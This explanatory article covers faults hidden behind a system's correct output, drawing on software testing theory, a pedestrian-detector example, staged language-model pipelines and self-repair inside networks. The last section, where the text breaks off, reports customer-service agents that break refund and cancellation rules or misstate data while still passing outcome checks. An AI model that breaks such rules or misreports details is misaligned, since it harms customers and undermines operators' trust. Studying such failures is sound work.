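# Detecting component faults hidden by the correct output of a whole system

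## What does it mean for a correct output to hide a fault?

A computer system usually carries out a complicated task by solving several smaller problems. The software of a self-driving car finds the objects around the car, predicts where they will move and chooses a path. A language-model agent (a program in which a language model works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a search engine) may look up some figures, convert their units and write an answer. The final result can be right even when the system gets one of the smaller problems wrong. An agent that looks up last year's trade figures instead of this year's may still name the right country as the largest exporter. Anyone who checks only the answer will count that run as a success, and the defect will stay in the system.

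Software engineers developed most of the vocabulary for faults hidden by correct output before machine learning made them common. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller trace the basic model to work from the 1980s. The model also applies to learned systems, with a few adjustments.

### Components, faults and failures

A *component* is a part of a system that solves one subproblem. It may be a separate program module, one step in an agent's work, or a function that a neural network has learned and that no engineer defined as a unit. A *fault* is a defect in a component that makes it produce a wrong intermediate result on some inputs. A *failure* is a wrong final output or action of the whole system.

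*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses nearly the same scheme but calls the wrong intermediate result an "error". It defines a fault as active while it causes an error and dormant otherwise, and notes that many errors never reach the part of the system's state that a user can perceive. *Masking* is the name for that case, in which a fault produces a wrong intermediate result but the final output is still correct. Software testers use the term *failed error propagation* when a wrong internal state never reaches the point where someone checks it.

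Whether a result is "intermediate" depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Avižienis and colleagues define a component as another system, itself made of components, down to whatever level of detail the analyst needs. If the system is a pedestrian detector, overlooking a pedestrian is a failure, but if the system is the whole car, the same miss is a wrong intermediate result that may or may not cause the car to fail.

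It is less obvious what makes an intermediate result *wrong*. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, observe that there are often several ways to repair a program, so nobody can say for certain which line was at fault or what the correct internal state would have been. As a practical rule, they count any departure from the state the programmer intended as an error. This works well enough for a pedestrian detector, since a pedestrian is either present or not. But it works badly for a layer in the middle of a large network, because no programmer intended any particular state there, and someone first has to say what the layer should compute.

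Authors also differ on whether a defect that never causes a failure is a fault. Voas and Miller say that, technically, it is not. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, likewise require at least one run in which the defect has a visible wrong effect. This convention suits a program with one fixed use better than a component that may be used in other systems. For example, a detector that overlooks pedestrians is defective even in a car whose other sensors happen to compensate every time.

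### Oracles, and the two meanings of "end to end"

In testing, an *oracle* is whatever decides whether an observed result is correct, such as a person, a stored list of expected answers or a second program. Bertolino and Strigini distinguish an oracle that compares only input and output from a more general one that also has access to the program's memory while it runs. If a run reaches the correct output through an unintended intermediate state, the more general oracle can reject it, but the one restricted to input and output must accept it.

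According to Jahangirova and colleagues, a developer can put an oracle at any point inside a piece of code, just before that code returns its result, just outside it, or at the end of the entire system's run. Moving the oracle outward can only lose information, so if the difference between the wrong state and the right one has vanished by the time the code returns, it will not reappear at the system's output.

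Even a well-placed oracle can miss faults. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) call an oracle *complete* if it passes every correct run and *sound* if every run it passes is correct. They write that oracles are rarely sound in practice, since an oracle that observes only some of a program's variables will miss errors in the others. Their notion of correctness can include the program's internal behaviour, and if the specification covers that behaviour, an oracle can judge every final output correctly and still be unsound.

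The phrase "end to end" causes some confusion because people use it for both a way of building a system and a way of checking one.

*End-to-end training* means fitting a whole system on pairs of inputs and final outputs, without labels for its intermediate results. For example, a network can be trained to match a human driver's steering and braking from camera images, without labels showing which part of an image is a pedestrian. An *output-only test*, which many engineers would call an end-to-end test, checks only the system's final output.

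How a system is trained affects whether a fault arises, and how it is tested affects whether anyone finds it. End-to-end training and output-only testing can each occur without the other. A team may build a self-driving car as a *modular pipeline*, a system of separately defined components that pass intermediate results to one another, and train its detector on thousands of labelled pedestrians. If the team then approves the car because it completed its test drives without a collision, it has tested only the output of a system that it did not train end to end. Another team may train one network end to end and still examine the inside, for instance by fitting a small classifier to predict from the network's internal activity whether a pedestrian is present, and comparing its predictions with the truth.

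### Three conditions for a visible fault

A fault shows up in the final output only if the system uses the faulty part, that part then produces a wrong state, and the wrong state changes the output. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) calls these steps execution, infection and propagation. Voas and Miller describe them as necessary and sufficient for failure, so a fault causes no failure if any one of them is missing.

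Jahangirova and colleagues give a small program that shows the difference. It takes a whole number x and should add 2 to it, but a faulty line multiplies it by 3 instead. If the result is positive, the next line replaces it with its remainder after division by 4. (Numbers that are not positive take another branch, which can be ignored here.)

The faulty line multiplies the input by 3 instead of adding 2, and the program then outputs the remainder after division by 4. With the input 4, the faulty line gives 12 instead of 6. The remainders are 0 and 2, so the output is wrong. With the input 5, it gives 15 instead of 7, but both numbers leave the remainder 3, so the output is correct and the wrong intermediate result is masked. A further case, not in the original example, is the input 1, where multiplying by 3 and adding 2 both give 3, so the faulty line runs without producing a wrong value.

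*An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) uses the term *coincidental correctness* for any run that executes a fault and still ends in a correct output. The term covers both input 1 and input 5, but only input 5 is a case of failed error propagation, because only input 5 produced a wrong state.

The conditions translate directly into probabilities. For a single fault and an input drawn at random from some stated distribution,

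$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{execution}) \times P(\text{infection} \mid \text{execution}) \times P(\text{propagation} \mid \text{infection})$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". Bertolino and Strigini arrange the same events as a tree and multiply along its branches, though they merge execution and infection into one step. In the small program, suppose that every whole number from 1 to 100 is equally likely. The faulty line always runs, so the first factor is 1. It gives a wrong value for every input except 1, so the second is 99/100. The output is wrong for exactly the 50 even numbers, so the third is 50/99. The product is one half. A tester would find this fault almost at once.

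Voas and Miller estimate these factors for a program with no known faults. To estimate execution, they run the program on random inputs and count how often it reaches a given line. For infection, they make a small change to that line and count how often the state afterwards differs from the original program's. If it differs in 345 of 1,000 executions, the estimate is 0.345. For propagation, they halt the program just after the line, overwrite one variable with a random value, let the program continue and check whether the output changes. If it changes in 3 of 10 runs, the estimate is 0.3. The method needs no oracle because it only compares an altered program with the unaltered one. The result is a forecast of how easily a fault at that line would stay hidden, if one existed.

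Voas's *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric* combines the estimates into a single score with a weighted sum instead of multiplying them. With equal weights, a line that always runs, always produces a wrong state when altered and never affects the output would score two thirds, even though it has no chance of causing a failure. Multiplying the estimates correctly gives zero.

To detect a fault, the tester must also check the part of the output that is wrong. *Ripples of a Mutation*, a 2024 conference study, followed more than 43,000 small artificial faults through 1.1 million test runs. Wrong states frequently propagated but did not always make a test fail. The tests would have caught a significant portion of the faults they missed if they had checked for the wrong states that had already propagated. Some faults therefore stay hidden only because the test oracle is weak, which is easier to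 fix than masking.

### A worked example: the overlooked pedestrian

In this example with invented numbers, a self-driving car has a component that detects pedestrians. A pedestrian is in the car's path in 1 of every 1,000 scenes, and the detector misses 2% of these pedestrians. In 90% of the scenes with a pedestrian, another cue would make the car stop anyway, such as a red light or the vehicle ahead braking. The detector raises no false alarms, and the car always stops for a pedestrian it has detected.

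The detector runs in every scene, but its fault concerns only scenes with a pedestrian, so "execution" here means that the input calls on the defective ability. This is the adjustment that learned components generally need, as they have no faulty line that either runs or doesn't. If misses and cues are independent of each other, the failure rate is

$$0.001 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.000002$$

or 2 scenes in a million. A million scenes break down like this:

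| Scenes | Detector's result | Car's action | Output-only test | Oracle at the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999,000 | correct (no pedestrian) | correct | passes | passes |
| 980 | correct (pedestrian found) | correct | passes | passes |
| 18 | wrong | correct | passes | rejects |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | rejects | rejects |

The car acts correctly in 99.9998% of scenes, although its detector misses 1 pedestrian in 50. Neither figure can be inferred from the other. The fault is masked in the 18 scenes in the third row. The 2 scenes in the last row are the *revealing cases*, the inputs on which this fault changes the final output. An output-only test can find the fault only on these inputs, and Jahangirova and colleagues note that this may take a great many tests when faults rarely reach the output.

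The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. The formula is exact, but its last factor has to be the share of *missed* pedestrians for whom no other cue stops the car. An engineer who has measured the cues over all pedestrian scenes has measured a different quantity. Fog, for example, might hide the pedestrian from the detector and the brake lights ahead from the car's other software. With the same 2% and 90%, there would be 20 failures per million if every miss fell in a scene without a helpful cue, and no failures if none did.

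The figure also applies only to one mix of scenes. Bertolino and Strigini stress that all these probabilities depend on the distribution of inputs as well as on the program. On a route past a school, where a pedestrian is in the path in 1 in 50 scenes, the same car with the same detector would fail in 40 scenes per million.

### Why a masked fault still matters

Masking is good for the passenger and the pedestrian, and engineers add redundant safeguards precisely so that faults do not turn into failures. Bertolino and Strigini similarly dispute the view that programs should always expose their faults readily. They argue that most programs contain bugs, and that a program is more useful the less often its bugs cause failures.

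The protection depends on circumstances that nobody may be tracking. Jahangirova and colleagues compare such faults to "unexploded mines", which a slight change in the environment can set off. In the example, the other cues are missing on an empty road at night, with no vehicle ahead and no traffic light. The failure rate under such conditions is ten times higher for the same frequency of pedestrians, even though the car is unchanged.

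Reuse has the same effect. If a company moves the detector into a delivery robot because of the car's record, the detector will still miss 1 pedestrian in 50, and the robot may have none of the cues that compensated for those misses in the car.

People may also rely on the intermediate result directly. Even though the car acts correctly, a city that uses the detector's logs to count pedestrians at a crossing will get a count about 2% too low, and an investigator who reads in the log that the path was clear will be misled about why the car stopped.

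## How can the whole be right when a part is wrong?

A fault stays hidden only when something between the faulty component and the final output undoes its effect. In the small program that multiplies by 3 instead of adding 2, taking the remainder after division by 4 does this. In the self-driving car, a red light does. Later components may also redo the work, take over from a broken part or learn to correct its consistent errors, and sometimes two faults cancel each other. The mechanism matters because some of these protections disappear as soon as anyone changes the system.

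### Later steps that discard information

The small program hides its fault according to a simple rule. For a positive input x, the faulty line gives 3x instead of x + 2, so the value is too large by

$$3x - (x + 2) = 2(x - 1)$$

The remainder stays the same whenever this difference is a multiple of 4, which happens for every odd x. When x is 5, the value is 8 too large and the fault stays hidden, but when x is 4, the value is 6 too large and the wrong remainder exposes the fault.

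*Squeeziness* (Clark and Hierons, 2011) uses an earlier version of the program, which leaves zero and negative numbers unchanged. With the input −5, the correct program outputs −3 and the faulty one −15. No error can vanish on that branch, because the code never turns two different values into the same one. Clark and Hierons call it a *collision* when a function maps two different inputs to the same output, and this kind of masking cannot happen without one.

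The less detail a system outputs, the more often correct and wrong intermediate results produce the same output. Jahangirova and colleagues describe a variant that returns only whether the result is at least 0. Input 4 no longer exposes the fault, because the correct result, 2, and the wrong result, 0, both give "true".

*Squeeziness* measures how much information a piece of code discards. It is the entropy of the code's input I minus the entropy of its output O:

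$$Sq(f) = H(I) - H(O), \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy, H, measures, in bits, how uncertain a value is before anyone sees it. Sixteen equally likely values have an entropy of 4 bits because it takes four yes-or-no questions to identify one.

Suppose the value just after the faulty line is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 16, so its entropy is 4 bits. The remainder is then equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which is 2 bits, so taking the remainder has a squeeziness of 2 bits. The variant that returns "true" for all of these numbers discards all 4 bits. Patel and colleagues give a less regular example, a function that multiplies two dice rolls. The 36 possible rolls have an entropy of 5.17 bits and the 18 possible products have 4.04 bits, so the squeeziness is 1.13 bits.

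Clark and Hierons simulated functions by dividing up to 100 million inputs at random into groups that share an output. They then compared squeeziness with the probability that two randomly chosen inputs give the same output. The correlations were all above 0.96, while a simpler measure, the number of inputs divided by the number of outputs, had correlations between 0.58 and 0.89. They did not check whether squeeziness predicts masking in real programs. Patel and colleagues later inserted small artificial faults into 18 C programs and estimated how often a wrong state failed to reach the output. The share of entropy that a program discards had a rank correlation of just over 0.77 with this estimate.

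Squeeziness can't predict perfectly how often a fault will be hidden, because it describes only the code after the fault. Two different numbers drawn at random from 1 to 16 have a 1 in 5 chance of leaving the same remainder when divided by 4. But the faulty line's error is hidden on about half of all positive inputs, because the error is always an even number. The fault would be visible on every input if the line's result were always 1 too large, and on none if it were always 4 too large.

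Learned systems discard information too. A self-driving car reduces a detailed scene to a few decisions such as braking or continuing. An agent comparing two countries' exports, 900 billion and 600 billion dollars, will still name the right country if it misreads the larger figure as 700 billion.

### Later steps that redo the work

A later component can also correct an error by going back to the original input. Suppose a customer asks an agent for the price of 12 tickets at 15 dollars each, and the agent's first step wrongly computes 170. The next step may multiply again and answer 180, but only if it receives the question as well as the 170.

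Bu, Peng and colleagues tested this difference in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026). They split the work of solving arithmetic word problems into four stages (extracting the data, setting up the calculation, computing the answer and formatting it) and used the same language model for each. Each later stage normally saw only the message from the stage before it. On every problem, they inserted a false intermediate step and a wrong answer into the first stage's message. In one condition the three later stages never saw the original problem, and in another all three did.

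They ran 120 problems on each of four open-weight models and measured *retention*, the pipeline's accuracy with the fault divided by its accuracy without it. A retention of 1 would mean the fault did not lower accuracy.

| Model | Fault-free accuracy, problem withheld | Retention, problem withheld | Fault-free accuracy, problem visible | Retention, problem visible | Retention, every word blanked |
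|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.567 | 0.368 | 0.867 | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.692 | 0.289 | 0.808 | 0.711 | 0.247 |
| Phi-4 | 0.833 | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.707 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.200 | 0.667 | 0.383 | 0.957 | 0.370 |

On Qwen3-14B, the faulty pipeline solved 25 problems without access to the original text and 72 with it. In all 72 cases, the first stage's message was wrong but the final answer was right.

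The last column shows that the content of the problem helped the later stages, rather than the length of the prompt. Bu and colleagues kept the problem's place in the prompt but replaced its words with blanks. With every word blanked, retention was low on all four models, and it rose as they uncovered more of the text. The denominator for these figures is the fault-free accuracy with the problem visible.

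Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. Without access to the problem, its pipeline solved only 24 of the 120 problems even with no inserted fault. The fault reduced this to 16, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A pipeline that already fails at most problems has little accuracy to lose, so the model's retention of 0.957 is easy to misread as the best result.

Some of the gain on the other models may not be recovery from the fault either. Qwen3-14B's gain of 0.392 under the fault was not distinguishable from the 0.300 that access to the problem added to its fault-free accuracy. A three-stage version of the pipeline gives clearer evidence of recovery, because access to the problem did not improve Qwen3-14B's fault-free accuracy there but still raised retention from 0.137 to 0.647.

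Most of the recovery came from the stage directly after the fault. When only that stage was given the problem, Qwen3-14B reached a retention of 0.762, and giving the problem to the other stages as well did not improve it further. Bu and colleagues call this repair "the single call in disguise", because a stage that is given the whole problem can more or less solve it alone. Asking the model directly for the answer beat the strict pipeline on three of the four models.

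But the faulty message sometimes affected the later stages. Bu and colleagues replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length while leaving the problem visible. On Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell from 0.600 to 0.408, so the message must have contained something useful despite its wrong answer. On Phi-4, accuracy rose by 0.242, so the message had done more harm than good. A correct final answer is therefore very weak evidence of whether the first stage helped, hindered or made no difference.

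These results concern one kind of fault at one point in the pipeline. The same fault hardly changed accuracy on tasks with a yes-or-no answer. Bu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible answers, which makes it another case of a coarse output hiding a fault.

### Spare capacity inside a network

Engineers often add a second sensor or computer to take over if the first one fails. Language models appear to develop similar backups during training, without anyone designing them.

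In the usual design, each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, and the model computes a score for every possible next word from the final total. Researchers can disable one part, for example by replacing its result with the one it gave for an unrelated text, and measure how far the score of the right word falls. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a part that directly adds 0.5 to the score. If the score falls by only 0.2 when that part is disabled, later parts have made up the remaining 0.3. This is called *self-repair*.

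In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They disabled one attention layer, which moves information between words, at a time. Often a later attention layer then contributed more. Other layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be the cause, although earlier researchers had suspected it was.

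Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models when they disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. But the repair was incomplete, and it varied so much from one word to the next that an average was misleading. Disabling a head sometimes raised the score. They attribute perhaps 30% of the effect to a normalisation step, which rescales the running total and amplifies whatever remains. They doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

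*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the supposed backup was already counteracting the disabled part in the intact model, rather than switching on after the damage. Suppose part A adds 10 to a score and part B subtracts 40% of whatever A adds, for a total of 6. When researchers disable A, B has nothing to subtract, so the total falls by 6 instead of 10. B appears to restore 4 points, but it is following the same rule as before.

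To tell the two accounts apart, Ahmad and colleagues turned a signal down in steps instead of removing it. They used four models that judged whether statements were true, and a setting λ that runs from 1 (the intact signal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). A backup that switches on should contribute the same amount until the signal gets weak and then jump. A part like B should change along a straight line,

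$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where E is the contribution of part r to the verdict, γ is a fixed slope and "own" is the contribution that does not depend on the signal. Of the 81 parts they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these it was negative, so they worked against the signal like part B, and the other 16 reinforced it. Lines that the researchers fitted at three settings also predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings fairly well.

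This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the cases they tested. It may not apply to every kind of self-repair, because they chose parts whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the relationship is no longer linear beyond λ = −1. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the effect to normalisation in the cases they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure, though the task was different.

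Spare capacity makes it hard to judge a part by disabling it alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks at eight attention heads in the model GPT-2 Small that earlier research had identified as backups. Ranking all heads by the damage from disabling each one separately hardly distinguished the backups from the rest, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that accounted for what happened after removing the three main heads scored 0.94.

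Not every function has such a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the connections that a model used to distinguish living from non-living things, then searching for a replacement. The search found no strong compact backup, though a backup spread thinly over many connections remains possible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also distinguishes self-repair from a different kind of redundancy, in which a search of an undamaged model can find structurally different circuits that do the same job.

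In all of these experiments, researchers damaged the network from outside. McGrath and colleagues point out that this kind of damage never occurs in normal use. The results show that a network can lose a part with little change to its output, but not how often it corrects a mistake that one of its own parts makes on an ordinary input.

### Components that learn each other's mistakes

Suppose a component in a self-driving car reports every distance as 10% shorter than it is, so a pedestrian 20 metres away appears to be 18 metres away. The planner learned to drive with this component, so it brakes when the reported distance is 18 metres, which is the right moment despite the error. If an engineer corrects the distances but leaves the planner alone, the car will brake when the pedestrian really is 18 metres away, 2 metres too late.

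*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares learned components with the parts of a tax program. A specification defines the correct income, deductions and tax return, so repairing one part should never make the whole program less correct. At worst, the repair uncovers another bug that was already there. A learned component usually has no such specification, and it may learn to compensate for common mistakes in its inputs. The paper also discusses an image-captioning system in which correcting one component made a caption worse.

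In the braking example, retraining the planner would solve the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining is not always enough. They call a change a *self-defeating improvement* if it improves one model but worsens another that depends on it, even after the dependent model is retrained.

Their analysis starts with an upstream model v, whose output goes to a downstream model w. It splits the difference between the error of the actual system and the lowest possible error into three terms:

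$$\underbrace{L(w^\dagger, v) - L(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{L(w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}}, v) - L(w^\dagger, v)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{L(w, v) - L(w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}}, v)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Here L is the expected error on the downstream task and w\* is the best possible solution. The model w† is the best one that has to work with v's output, w† with the subscript H is the best of the type the team has chosen, and w is the one that training actually produced. Improving v on its own task can increase any of the three terms:

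- The upstream error rises if v discards something that w needs. A model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which is bad for a downstream model that identifies breeds.
- The approximation error rises if w is too simple to use the better input. For example, the more accurate output may call for a curved boundary between two classes when w can only draw a straight one.
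- The estimation error rises if w could use the better input in principle but would need more training examples than the team has.

Wu and colleagues then built a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. One model estimates how far each point shifts between the left and right images (the *disparity*), and the system converts these shifts into distances. They compared two versions of this model and retrained the detectors for each. The table gives results for one of their two detector types. The detection scores are average precision (higher is better).

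| Disparity model | Average disparity error | Cars | Pedestrians | Pedestrians, detector trained only on those within 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.28 | 39.91 | 34.42 | 30.53 |
| Improved | 1.21 | 38.75 | 27.64 | 34.20 |
| True disparities | 0 | 68.06 | 55.19 | 55.19 |

The improved model made car detection slightly worse. The model's error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 further away. Most cars in the data were relatively far away, so Wu and colleagues think the upstream error increased.

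The drop for pedestrians must have another cause, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distances had improved. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detector had trouble learning from distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new distances helped. The other type of detector showed the same small loss for cars but almost no change for pedestrians in the comparable test, so the large drop depends on the detector.

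With perfect disparities, both scores were much higher than with either model. More accurate distances are therefore worth having, but a modest improvement in accuracy can make the system worse. The experiment does not isolate individual masked errors, but it shows that a team that accepts a change only when the final score rises may keep the component that is worse at its own task.

### Faults that cancel, and averages that conceal

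Two faults can also cancel by accident. An agent might read a figure in thousands as if it were in millions, and later mistakenly divide by 1,000, which undoes the first error and makes the final answer correct.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, calculate how likely this is. They imagine a program in two successive parts, each with a fault, and a test input that exposes the fault in the first part when the second is sound. The faulty second part now receives a wrong value. If it could be any function at all, with equal probability, its output for that value is equally likely to be any of the n possible outputs. The chance that it happens to be the correct one is

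$$P(\text{masking}) = \frac{n^{m-1}}{n^m} = \frac{1}{n}$$

where m is the number of values the second part can receive. That is 1 in 1,000 for a program with 1,000 possible outputs, but one half for a yes-or-no answer. In 25 software projects, more than 99% of the fault combinations that Gopinath and colleagues examined remained visible to the tests that had found their individual faults.

The formula covers only faults in separable steps. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a line that should swap two variables, `x,y = y,x`. Two small changes turn it into `x,y = x,y`, which swaps nothing. Because both changes affect the same operation, the researchers treat the result as a single new fault with its own behaviour.

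The assumption that any function is equally likely is a poor one for learned components, because training favours combinations that give the right final output, and therefore faults that cancel. Suppose an object is 20 metres away, a camera estimates 22 metres, a radar estimates 18, and the planner averages the two to get 20. If an engineer repairs only the camera, the average drops to 19.

Retraining could teach this planner to rely on the camera. Wu and colleagues construct a harder case, in which a downstream model receives only a yes or no from each of two other models. The two models make opposite errors, which happen to give the downstream model enough information to separate two classes perfectly. If one of the two models stops making errors, that information is lost, and retraining the downstream model cannot recover it. Components trained together on final outputs alone can even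 learn a *reasoning shortcut*, in which wrong intermediate concepts combine to produce the right labels.

Averages can conceal a fault in a different way. The detector in the earlier example misses 2% of pedestrians. If 5% of pedestrians are children, this figure is compatible with missing 1% of adults and 21% of children:

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 21\% = 2\%$$

An average can hide errors in a small group of results because it gives that group little weight. This is not masking in the strict sense, since nothing has corrected the individual results and some of them may lead to failures. For example, the average error of Wu and colleagues' disparity model improved while its errors at long range grew.

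### Is masking just another word for robustness?

Engineers add redundant safeguards to mask faults on purpose, but the same masking can still be a defect when it arises in a neural network or an agent. Even fault-tolerant designs depend on someone finding and repairing the broken part, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose three computers answer the same yes-or-no question and the system gives the majority answer. Each computer is wrong in 1% of cases, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two computers are wrong, which happens in about 3 of 10,000 cases. Now one computer breaks and always gives the wrong answer. The majority is then wrong whenever either of the other two makes a mistake, which happens in about 200 of 10,000 cases. The risk is nearly 70 times higher, yet the system still answers correctly 98% of the time. More often than not, a 30-question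 test would find no wrong answers. If the system records each computer's vote, however, the log will show the broken computer in the minority on almost every question.

It therefore matters whether the system records the disagreement, and some mechanisms make that easier than others. An agent that redoes a calculation can compare the new result with the earlier one and report a mismatch. The remainder operation works on only one value, so it has nothing to compare. A planner that has learned to brake at a reported 18 metres also has only one value, and its logs will look normal until someone measures the real distance.

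## How often are faults found behind correct results?

To count masked faults, researchers need to know what the intermediate results should have been. For conventional software, they can run the faulty program and a repaired version on the same input and see where the intermediate results differ. Language models have no repaired version, so researchers judge them against written rules, security checks or a grader's opinion of each step. The resulting rates range from 0% to 78%, and much of the difference comes from what each study counts.

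### Real bugs in Java programs

Jahangirova and colleagues studied 386 of the 395 real bugs in Defects4J, a public collection from six Java projects that stores each bug with its repair. They chose the bugs whose repair changes code inside a *method*, Java's name for a block of code that other code can call.

Comparing the two versions line by line fails when the repair adds or deletes lines, so the researchers turned both versions into trees of statements and found the fewest changes, insertions and deletions that transform one tree into the other. They compared the variables at the statements that both versions share.

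One of their examples is a method that adds 1 to its input and then takes the remainder after division by 4. A repair might insert a line between these steps that multiplies the value by 3. The researchers compare the two versions just before the remainder step, which in the repaired version is after the inserted line. With the input 1, they would find 2 in the faulty version and 6 in the repaired one, but both values leave a remainder of 2.

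To get enough runs, the researchers used a test generator to execute the faulty lines of each method about 1,000 times with different inputs. This worked for 329 methods and produced 258,372 runs. In 53.8% of the runs, the bug changed something visible outside the method. In the others, the two versions agreed at every point of comparison. No run had a wrong state that arose inside the method and disappeared before the method returned.

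The repairs help explain this. In 35% of the methods, the repair changes a return statement or adds a condition under which the method returns or stops early, so a wrong value has no later steps to pass through. In 13% of the bugs, the later steps always preserve the error. For example, one method multiplies each term of a sum by a weight when it should divide, and returns the wrong sum directly to the caller.

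Such masking may still happen even though the study found no cases. The researchers placed no comparison points inside loops, so they could have missed masking there. They calculate that the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 1.4 in 100,000 runs, but they treat every run as independent evidence, even though hundreds of runs exercise the same bug. If we count the 329 methods instead of the runs, finding no cases is still compatible with masking in about 1% of methods.

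The researchers then repeated the experiment with artificial faults, which a tool creates by making small changes to the code. For a third measurement, they used real bugs again but ran a whole program, the Closure Compiler, which shortens JavaScript code. They gave it JavaScript files and compared the output files.

| Faults | Where the comparison ends | Runs | Masked runs | Share of all runs | Share of runs with a wrong state |
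|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | outside the method | 258,372 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Artificial | outside the method | 889,375 | 33,362 | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Real | output of the whole program | 528 | 60 | 11.4% | 12.4% |

The percentages are shares of runs, not of bugs. The reported rates (the fifth column) include runs in which the fault did no damage. The last column excludes those runs, so it is closer to the probability of masking once something has gone wrong.

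The 11.4% is based on few bugs, since the 5,070 input files reached only 22 of the compiler's 132. Eighteen of those bugs had no masked runs, and one of the other four accounts for 41 of the 60 masked runs. Without that bug, the rate falls to 5.8%. The experiment is better evidence of where wrong states disappear than of how often they do. In 52 of the 60 masked runs, the wrong state was still visible when the faulty method returned and disappeared later in the compiler. Testing that method alone, with the same input and a thorough oracle, would have caught it.

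### Why earlier rates range from 5% to 78%

Jahangirova and colleagues also collected the rates from eight earlier studies. Some of these studies counted coincidental correctness, which includes runs where the fault executes without producing a wrong state. Others counted only failed error propagation, and two reported both.

| Faults | Language | Coincidental correctness | Failed error propagation |
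|---|---|---|---|
| 12 real | C | | 78% |
| 38 real | C | 53.75% | |
| 3,000 artificial | C | 36% | |
| 115 artificial | C | 56.26% | |
| 18 artificial | C | 20.4% | |
| 1,408 artificial | C | 4.89% | 9.85% |
| 148 artificial | Java and C | 56.4% | 15.7% |
| 137 artificial | Java | | 43.4% |
| 19 artificial | Java | 7.4% | |

The labels mean different things in different rows. Coincidental correctness can't have a rate of 4.89% if it includes failed error propagation, which has a rate of 9.85%. The researchers who studied 148 faults, for example, later distinguish a "weak" form of coincidental correctness, in which the fault did no damage, from a "strong" form, in which a wrong state disappeared before the output. By these definitions, their 56.4% covers only the weak form.

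The programs differ as well. Each of the two rates for real faults in C comes from a single program, one of about 1,000 lines and the other of about 6,000. Four of the eight studies drew on the same collection of small programs. Masking also varies between faults, so an average over many faults is a poor predictor for any one of them. In the study of 148 artificial faults, 41 were never masked, and one was masked in 3,133 of 3,155 tests.

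What a study counts can change its result, even for the same bugs. In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) also examined the Defects4J bugs, but they counted the projects' own tests instead of generated runs. For each bug, students wrote a check that reports when the faulty code has just produced a wrong state, and two of the researchers validated it.

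In 35,466 cases, a test passed although the check had reported a wrong state. Only 930 tests failed. The 35,466 cases make up 97% of the tests in which the bug produced a wrong state and 30% of the tests that call a faulty method. They are 2.3% of all tests, because most tests never call a faulty method.

The 97% is not directly comparable with the 0% and 12.4% of Jahangirova and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything visible outside a method, or the complete output file. A project's own test passes if its few assertions hold, so the 97% includes cases where a wrong result reached the output but no assertion checked it. Most of the tests that existed when developers introduced the real bugs in such a collection also probably failed to detect them, which would raise the share of passing tests.

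Both studies nevertheless suggest that wrong states tend to vanish outside the faulty method. In nine faulty versions of two other programs, Abou Assi and colleagues found that every masked error disappeared after the faulty method had returned. In the Defects4J projects, the path from the wrong state to the output was longer in masked runs than in failing ones and contained more operations that discard information, such as taking a remainder. The effect was strong in four of the projects and weak in two. The Closure Compiler, whose tests call 734 methods on average, had 89 masked tests for every failure, compared with 7 for the other five projects combined.

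### Customer-service agents that break the rules

For an agent, a written policy can take the place of a repaired program. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language-model agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up and change database records, and its instructions state which refunds, changes and cancellations it may grant. Success on the benchmark depends mainly on the final state of the database and the actions the agent took.

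The researchers tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and ran every task four times. A further language model, GPT-4.1, played the customers. They then checked each conversation in six ways:

- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions follow the rules.
- **Policy faithfulness:** its statements about the rules are true.
- **Data faithfulness:** prices, times and other details match what its tools returned.
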